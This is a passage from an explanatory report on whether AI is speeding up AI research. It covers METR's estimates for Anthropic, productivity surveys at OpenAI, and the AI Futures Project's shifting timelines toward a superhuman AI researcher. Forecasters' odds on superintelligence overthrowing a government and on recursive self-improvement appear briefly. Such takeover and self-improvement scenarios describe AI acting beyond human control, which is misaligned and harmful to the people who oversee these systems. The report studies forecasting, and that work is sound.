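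METR used a harder version, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It then calculated what it calls each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people's improvements overtake the AI's. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

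The contest is closer to research at a leading company, because many capable people have already found the easy improvements. AI still found something they had missed, and the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle be used, although many were not very original.

Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude's agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made it the kind of problem AI is best at. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

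In a test of research judgement, a model chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately selected 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic says that this is not a like-for-like comparison of people and AI. The test can show that newer models choose better than older ones, but a model could choose better than the researchers at most of these moments and still have worse judgement in ordinary work.

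### How AI can speed up research it can't finish

A researcher can save a lot of time with an agent that usually fails to finish the job alone. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, and an agent completes it unaided 35% of the time. The researcher spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The task then takes the researcher 4.4 hours on average, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast.

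In practice, a failed attempt is often partly right. If an hour of correction is enough in 40% of cases, and the researcher has to start again in only 25%, the average falls to 2.4 hours. The researcher is then 2.5 times as fast, although the agent still succeeds alone only 35% of the time. But the gain in this invented example can also disappear. If checking takes three hours because mistakes are hard to find, and the researcher has to redo every failed task, the average is 6.9 hours, which is slower than working without AI. TechRadar notes that at OpenAI, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

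By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian report, and agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day that month, four times as much as in August. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, but it doesn't show how valuable, because the company pays the bill.

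OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it may be a better guide because respondents had to weigh AI against something else they wanted. The choice was still hypothetical, and people who have reorganised their work around agents may find it hard to imagine working without them.

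Todd estimates that researchers who are 1.6 times as productive make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times Epoch's, though the two figures cover different periods and the agreement may be a coincidence. Anthropic's index rose much faster. Either Anthropic gets more out of its agents or, as Naam thinks, more of its progress came from catching up.

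OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came mostly from people. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who work on the main training run had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. A colleague thought he was still better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but he was not at all sure this would last.

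Anthropic argues that progress can compound even if AI never learns to choose research directions well. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what fails, fix it and try again, and AI now does this well. If choosing directions is only a few per cent of the work, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect the present speed-up to grow, but a weaker reason to expect a self-sustaining loop, because the number of good directions people can think of would eventually limit the pace.

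The two milestones that forecasters watch most closely depend on different parts of this evidence. A company reaches the first, Automated Coder, when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. OpenAI's staff would rather lose 40% of their colleagues for three months than their coding AI, so they appear to be some way from that milestone but no longer very far. The second, Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires AI to match the company's best people at choosing what to investigate, and OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas.

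## How forecasters turned the evidence into new dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts four times since it published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, and has explained its reasons each time. Its dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and by November 2026 they were again close to those in the scenario.

| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Median | Main reason |
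|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2028 | He had moved it from 2027, which was still his most likely single year |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (somewhat stronger than AC) | Lifland | 2030 | The group's model gave December 2028, but he allowed for unknown problems |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | In a new model, AI helped less before it could do all the coding |
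| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | Early 2032 | As above |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him |
| April 2026 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Three methods gave similar dates |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead | January 2029 | His first forecast: the model's result, held with less confidence |
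| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | January 2030 | The model's result, plus time for data shortages and unknown errors |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | All the authors | 35% to 65% before 2028 | As above |

The November rows concern harder milestones than the rows above them, so the forecasts changed by more than the difference between the dates. In August, Lifland gave AC about a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. In November, he expected a SAR, which is harder to achieve, in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast changed less because he had already given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

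### Why the forecasts lengthened in 2025

AI 2027 depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, but its team did not think one was more likely than not that year. Astral Codex Ten, whose author was on the team, reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept the 2027 date partly because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year. When a forecaster allows for long delays, their median is often later than the year they think most likely.

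Readers who took the scenario as a firm prediction therefore thought the forecast had changed more in December 2025 than it had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. Kokotajlo said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030.

The December forecasts came from the AI Futures Project's new simulation, the AI Futures Model, which put the automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group attributed much of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says the earlier model also ignored that improvements get harder to find, and that correcting this added one to two years. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026), a Japanese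 trade article, instead emphasises shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. It gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's own explanation matters more for what followed, because METR later estimated the same early speed-up at Anthropic. Soon after the December update, before the group knew METR's result, one of its authors told a reader that he was eager for real-world data on the speed-up to compare with the model's predictions.

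Other forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 too. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 now required a fairly large breakthrough. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, the predicted date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over one year.

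80,000 Hours traces the change of mood to reasoning models. Many people had hoped that models trained on mathematics and code would also improve at messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains came from giving them more time to think. Companies had started from almost no thinking time and did not have enough chips to increase it by the same factor again.

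### Why they shortened in 2026

Coding agents then improved faster than the group had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that AC would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but because of Claude Opus 4.6, he came to think one year would be enough. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his date for AC forward by about six months.

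Cotra had a similar surprise. In January 2026 she forecast that the best model's 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

By August, METR's task suite could no longer measure the best models well, and nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to AC. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive. One used AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The other, which they trusted most, used coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

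The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that corresponds to AC at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting point and the doubling time.

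| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (the top of the range in METR's experiment, which METR thought too low) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months (from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction) | November 2027 |
| 4 (the average in Anthropic's April survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues argue that the surveys can give a useful growth rate even if staff overestimate their gains, as long as the overestimate has not grown from one survey to the next. But the present level of the gains also matters, and estimates of it range from 1.2 to 4.

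The full model gave Kokotajlo similar AC dates whether he used uplift, revenue or time horizons, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs to all three calculations. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model.

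Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. The group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in April. At 75% of that speed, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

The August update also made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower, because AI in the model no longer benefits from better algorithms before a company has trained a new system with them. Halstead went further and set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his runs, to allow for delays that might be missing from the model.

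### The November calculation

METR found that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have made the index rise 1.72 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

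Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires staff to be much more than 1.7 times as productive. By Todd's estimate, staff who are 1.6 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of only 1.2. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, a speed-up of 1.7 requires staff to be about four times as productive. In August, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at a factor of 2.

The new figure is also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the group had judged that reality was behind the scenario. The August grade averaged many measures, and AI's effect on research had lagged well behind the rest. The November comparison uses only AI's effect on research.

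To turn the speed-up into a date, Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and then their full model.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
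| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and gets no further help from automation. It gives two dates because Lifland and colleagues ran it with and without uncertainty in its inputs. The labour method depends on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues think these estimates may be too high, but they also think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious.

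Anthropic's automation levels are based on the company's ratings of its own work, and the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the earlier ones. The fourth method uses the observation that each new index point seems to help researchers more than the one before. It gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the help must have grown faster to reach its present level, and the method gives July.

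Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software explosion is possible. Forethought had put the chance of that at about 50%, so this result addresses a narrower question than the others. The six methods that agree on 2027 or 2028 are also not fully independent, because two of them use the same self-reports.

The full model gives the earliest date. Each run draws its inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose, then simulates how AI's help changes the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues kept the ranges but discarded every run that did not match METR's figures. In the remaining runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, three months after they published.

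This is earlier than the straight-line dates because the model lets further automation speed up progress and because the remaining runs usually start from better research taste. In the median case, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, mentioned in the August update, give this some support, since Claude Opus 5 equalled "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. But choosing what to investigate is the hardest part of research taste to check, and at OpenAI the key ideas still came mostly from people.

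Adding an earlier data point made the forecast slower. Lifland and colleagues also required the AI-caused speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026. Many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May, so they were rising more steeply. For example, if a run went from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November, its gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 2.1 months. If it went from 1.2 to 1.7, the gain doubled every 3.3 months. If these rates continued, the gain would quadruple in 4.3 months in the first case and 6.6 months in the second.

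### Why the model had been wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that is close to the AC milestone. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

Several things could explain the gap between the August and November figures. AI may have made staff much more productive than the group assumed, or extra productivity may speed up progress more than Todd's estimate implies. AI may also help with parts of research other than coding, or METR's figure may be too high.

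These explanations imply different forecasts. If AI mainly writes code faster, its help should level off once coding no longer holds up research. If AI is also getting better at choosing experiments, its help could keep growing for much longer. The filtered model cannot show which explanation is right, because it keeps any run that reaches 1.7, whatever the reason. Some of those runs may match the present by accident and predict 2027 poorly.

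### How much depends on METR's estimate

Lifland and colleagues say many kinds of evidence influenced them, METR's report more than any other. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's figure, and METR gave the figure a wide range.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude replot METR's graph of the published index and found that a different history fitted it quite well, in which the index made a large one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The table applies the same calculation to each figure, assuming that AI always caused 80% of the acceleration.

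| Overall acceleration | Source of the figure | AI-caused speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | METR's result with all developers' models included | 1.32 |
| 1.63 | dprkay's slope after a one-off jump | 1.50 |
| 1.9 | METR's index result for Anthropic | 1.72 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 2.6 |

A figure of 1.24 or 1.32 would have left little to explain, since Greenblatt had expected about that much. The 80% is a guess too. If AI caused only half of an acceleration of 1.9, its own contribution would be 1.45. The estimates also fall, from 1.72 to 1.61 and from 2.6 to 2.1, if Anthropic's pace is compared with what it would have been without AI rather than with the old pace.

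The straight-line forecast depends less on the acceleration than one might expect. In it, AI covers the remaining distance to a SAR in the 10 to 12 months after September 2026. If the true pace were 1.4 times the old one instead of 1.9, the same distance would take 14 to 16 months, and a SAR would arrive between November 2027 and January 2028. Even at the old pace, it would arrive between about April and August 2028. This rough calculation suggests that the date depends more on how good AI's research taste already is than on whether METR's figure is exactly right. If AI is much further from the best human researchers than the forecasters think, a doubled pace won't produce a SAR in 2027.

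The filtered model depends much more directly on METR's estimate, because it treats that uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by at least 1.7 times. Suppose also that METR would report a figure that high 60% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real speed-up were smaller. If METR does report such a figure, the forecaster should raise the probability from 4% to 20%. The filtered model would raise it to 100%, because it keeps only the runs that match the report.

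A proponent can answer that nobody fully trusted the model that produced the 4%. Someone who had allowed for errors in the model might have started at 15%, and the same evidence would then justify raising that to about 51%. Everything in this example except the 4% is invented, but it shows that how much a forecaster should update depends on how much they trusted the old model and how reliable METR's estimate is. Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR at some point in 2027, rather than simply adopting the filtered result of February.

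The limited evidence from other companies points to a smaller change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. It also reports that Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

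### What other forecasters expect

Many forecasters gave new dates in the three weeks after METR's report. Patel interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, one of the sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite. He defended his own forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). For comparison, the table includes two group forecasts from before the report, one from Metaculus' question list of July 2026 and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

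| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nothing slows development |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
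| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

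Christiano's event is the most extreme in the table, and he gives it a high probability within a very short time. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

Before making this forecast, Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still holds that view, and now says that people who expect today's systems to take over all office work misunderstand what automating a job involves. But he expects recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence anyway.

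Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed less than Patel had expected. They thought the difference between 20% and more than 50% was not huge, and that society needs a plan either way. Their expectations for the following year differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

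The institute's medians are 15 to 18 years later than Metaculus' date, partly because the institute's definition depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. The institute's survey ended in May and Metaculus' date is from July, so both came before METR's report. By July, Metaculus' date was already about a year earlier than it had been at the end of 2025, if both dates refer to the same question.

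METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, is the closest thing to an earlier forecast of what METR measured. It asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median expert put the chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. Neither group thought success on day-long research tasks would be very informative, since many of them expected AI to master those by 2027 anyway.

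Nobody has yet shown that AI can do month-long research projects better than people, but METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast. If that is correct, progress accelerated substantially with weaker AI than the participants had in mind. They were still right about the likely source, because both groups expected the supply of chips to accelerate less than the improvements developers make after a model's main training run, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

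### Who has not revised, and why

Some people hardly changed their forecasts because they had already expected an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he made only minor updates after METR's report because he had made the major ones earlier. In *AI #194*, he judges that there has been "too much updating" since the report, and that only part of it makes up for earlier caution. He advises readers to prepare both for great disruption in 2027 and for a mostly normal-looking 2029. If development continues at full speed, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

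Naam has not adopted the shorter dates because OpenAI's and Google's records show AI doing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position as he considered newer evidence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he gives two main objections to the AI Futures Project's update.

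METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely driver. If experiments account for much of a 1.9-fold acceleration and AI caused only 40% of it, AI's own contribution would be a factor of 1.36. METR had access to internal figures that Tadepalli lacks and still guessed that AI caused 80%, so his explanation is only a possibility, though outsiders can't rule it out.

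Tadepalli's other objection applies even if METR is entirely right. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, which is evidence about when a SAR will arrive. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, so faster research brings both milestones closer. He points out that METR's report contains no evidence for that assumption. Someone who doubted the assumption before November can accept a SAR in 2027 and still reject a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year.

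## What evidence would settle the dispute

An observation can settle a dispute only if the two sides predict different results in advance. Otherwise both can say the result supports them, as they did with METR's November finding. Proponents see the doubled pace at Anthropic as the start of a takeoff, while Lambert had already predicted a year of rapid progress without one.

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a reader's confidence in a view. The reader multiplies the odds that the view is right by how many times likelier the result is if the view is right than if it is wrong. For example, using invented numbers, a reader might give proponents of a fast takeoff a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7. A result four times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong raises the odds to 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%. A result only 1.2 times as likely raises the probability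 to 34%.

Five independent results of the weaker kind would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 52%, but such results are rarely independent. A new coding agent can raise code output, staff survey scores and a company's ratings of its own automation all at once. Not seeing a result is also evidence. If the proponents gave the stronger result an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 20%, its absence would lower the reader's estimate from 30% to about 10%.

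### Evidence that both sides expect

Lines of code are weak evidence because both sides can explain an increase. Proponents can attribute Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to AI taking over research, while sceptics can attribute it to AI writing code quickly. The extra code may also not be useful. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

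Self-reports have the same weakness, because staff who like working with agents will report large gains whether or not their company's research speeds up.

A single benchmark record may be weak evidence about the trend. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) covers a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. An AI system from Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made gains of similar size before, and the record has not clearly been falling faster since AI entered the contest.

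### Where the predictions differ

The table lists observations that would favour one side. "Inferred" marks a prediction that follows from a side's other views, although nobody on that side has made it in this form.

| Observation | Proponents expect | Sceptics expect | Who can measure it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research with 1,000 times the labour and the same chips | 10 to 32 times as fast (inferred) | About 4.5 times as fast (inferred) | AI companies | None published |
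| Pace of progress over several model generations, with steady growth in computing power | Keeps rising | Levels off after one step | AI companies; outsiders once models are public | Too early to say |
| AI carries out an important stage of training unaided | In 2027 (inferred) | Later, or only in narrow stages (inferred) | AI companies and evaluators inside them | Not yet at Anthropic in October 2026 |
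| Discoveries outside benchmarks | Faster in most fields, including algorithms (inferred) | Faster only where checking is cheap (inferred) | Anyone | Sharply faster in cyber security, somewhat in mathematics, not clearly in algorithms |
| How fast new models improve at predicting text | Faster still, perhaps suddenly in 2027 | Slower again after a backlog of ideas and chips runs out (inferred) | AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures |
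| Length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time | Catches up with benchmarks (inferred) | Falls further behind | AI companies | Far slower growth at OpenAI from June to October 2026 than forecasts implied |

The speeds in the first row come from the earlier formula for labour and chips, with equal weights. The proponents' range uses Davidson's elasticities of 0.83 to 1, and the sceptics' figure uses the 0.7 that Epoch AI's researchers took from manufacturing. Both the sceptics' prediction and the result in the last row come from Naam.

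### Experiments that vary chips and labour separately

Historical records can't show how well AI labour replaces computing power, as Whitfill and Wu found when they got two contradictory answers from the same data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, argues that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress.

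Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves the software. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more chips to the people and projects they consider most promising. To measure the elasticity fully, a company would also have to vary AI labour while keeping the chips for experiments fixed.

A test of how well research labour can substitute for computing power would have to vary the labour a lot. If the two have equal weights, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and 1.8 times as fast at 0.5, a gap that ordinary differences between teams could hide. With 100 times the labour, research is 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 2 times as fast at 0.5. A company could not run this test with human staff, but it could give some teams 100 times as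 many AI agents as others. It would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run the experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Another experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. A company could train an old algorithm on today's data and a current algorithm on old data, then compare the gains. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

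Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone will settle the question. Only a company that can afford a frontier training run can check whether a method works at that scale. An experiment lasting a few weeks would miss gains from reorganising research around plentiful AI labour, which Davidson expects to be large. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather study what stops AI from doing the real tasks involved, such as its need for many examples and its difficulty learning on the job.

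A new rule at Anthropic could allow a small version of the experiment. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. If Anthropic then gave the model to randomly chosen teams and made the others wait longer, it could measure how much the model helps. Two weeks is too short to see an effect on large experiments, but a few months might be enough.

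### Whether the pace keeps rising

The most direct practical test of whether AI progress can sustain itself is to see whether each generation of models improves faster than the last while computing power grows at a steady rate. A more direct test would require companies to stop hiring people and buying chips, which they won't do.

Each leading company's progress may have sped up only once so far. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous series of posts on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. The industry's best scores did not double their pace a second time, to four times the original rate. Anthropic may therefore have gained from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and coding agents may have contributed less than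 METR believes.

This explanation predicts that Anthropic's scores will keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI's own help caused the change, the line should get steeper as the models improve. It will take time to tell which prediction is right. dprkay gives the recent rate on Anthropic's index as 29 points a year. Suppose that rate climbs steadily over the next year and nearly doubles again, to 55.

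| Time from now | Gain at a steady 29 points a year | Gain if the rate climbs to 55 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.3 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 14.5 | 17.8 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 29 | 42 | 13 |

After three months the two predictions differ by only 0.8 points. Two of Anthropic's unreleased models differ by twice that much from public models that dprkay thinks are versions of the same pretrained models. One strong release in early 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence for either prediction, but by the end of the year the two should be easy to tell apart.

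Epoch AI has a suitable way to test whether AI progress is accelerating. It fits several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, and checks which curve best predicts scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capabilities it tested, apparently because of reasoning models.

The choice of scale can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a gain of 10 points on a capabilities index doesn't necessarily mean the same increase in ability at every level. Several measures could also have the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

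Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing the measure beforehand. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth in effective compute over a two-year period. Even so, some participants appear to have understood the question differently.

### Whether AI can train a model unaided

People disagree about what it means for AI to do research by itself. Cunningham and colleagues set a strict standard, which requires AI to make improvements at least as good as human researchers' without help and at the same cost. A company could test this by having AI carry out one important stage of training, such as designing the main run, with no human corrections. A human team would do the same job with the same computing power, and the company would compare the finished models.

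Judging by METR's findings, AI had not reached this standard at Anthropic in October. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future". OpenAI says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, but a contribution to a design that people chose and corrected would not meet the standard.

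If AI still could not run an important stage of training by the end of 2027, despite much more computing power, forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year would have been wrong. Success would be less informative. It would make forecasts of early milestones much more credible, but it would not show that progress sustains itself, because that also depends on the returns to research.

### Whether discoveries speed up outside benchmarks

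If AI is transforming research, both test scores and the rate of discovery should be rising. In their August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. They counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, because AI may also help people who don't mention it.

The change was clearest in cyber security. The table shows how many security flaws were found in four well-known sources of software.

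| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

The practical effect was smaller. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of known flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to exploit rose by 10%. Attackers may take months to exploit a new flaw, so this gap could close. Companies also spent far more looking for flaws, which would have turned up more of them even without better AI.

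Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics on the main preprint site rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from five established lists of open problems, one of them only partly. In late November, after their study, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

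The note found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which matter most for a software intelligence explosion. It covered seven records of progress, including a contest to train a small language model quickly, chess software, data compression and methods for multiplying matrices. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI made five of the contributions to the language-model contest, but they account for a fairly small share of its progress.

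This result is awkward for both sides. Proponents would expect AI to speed up work so similar to AI research. Many sceptics should have expected an acceleration too, because they think AI does best where a machine can easily check the answer, as it can in most of these contests. Cunningham and Rush call the result "somewhat of a puzzle". They suggest that people may have spent less on algorithms than on security flaws, that the work may be harder for AI, or that the data may be poor.

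Secrecy could also explain the flat records. AI companies have good reasons to hide improvements to their algorithms, and Anthropic has limited the help its public model Fable 5 gives with building frontier models. Results in public contests could therefore stay flat while progress inside the companies speeds up. This means the flat records don't prove that AI isn't helping, though proponents can't cite hidden discoveries as evidence that it is.

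*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found a similar gap between activity and results in scientific papers. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself, but papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. The study dates from June, before the largest mathematical results, and counting theorems doesn't measure their importance.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

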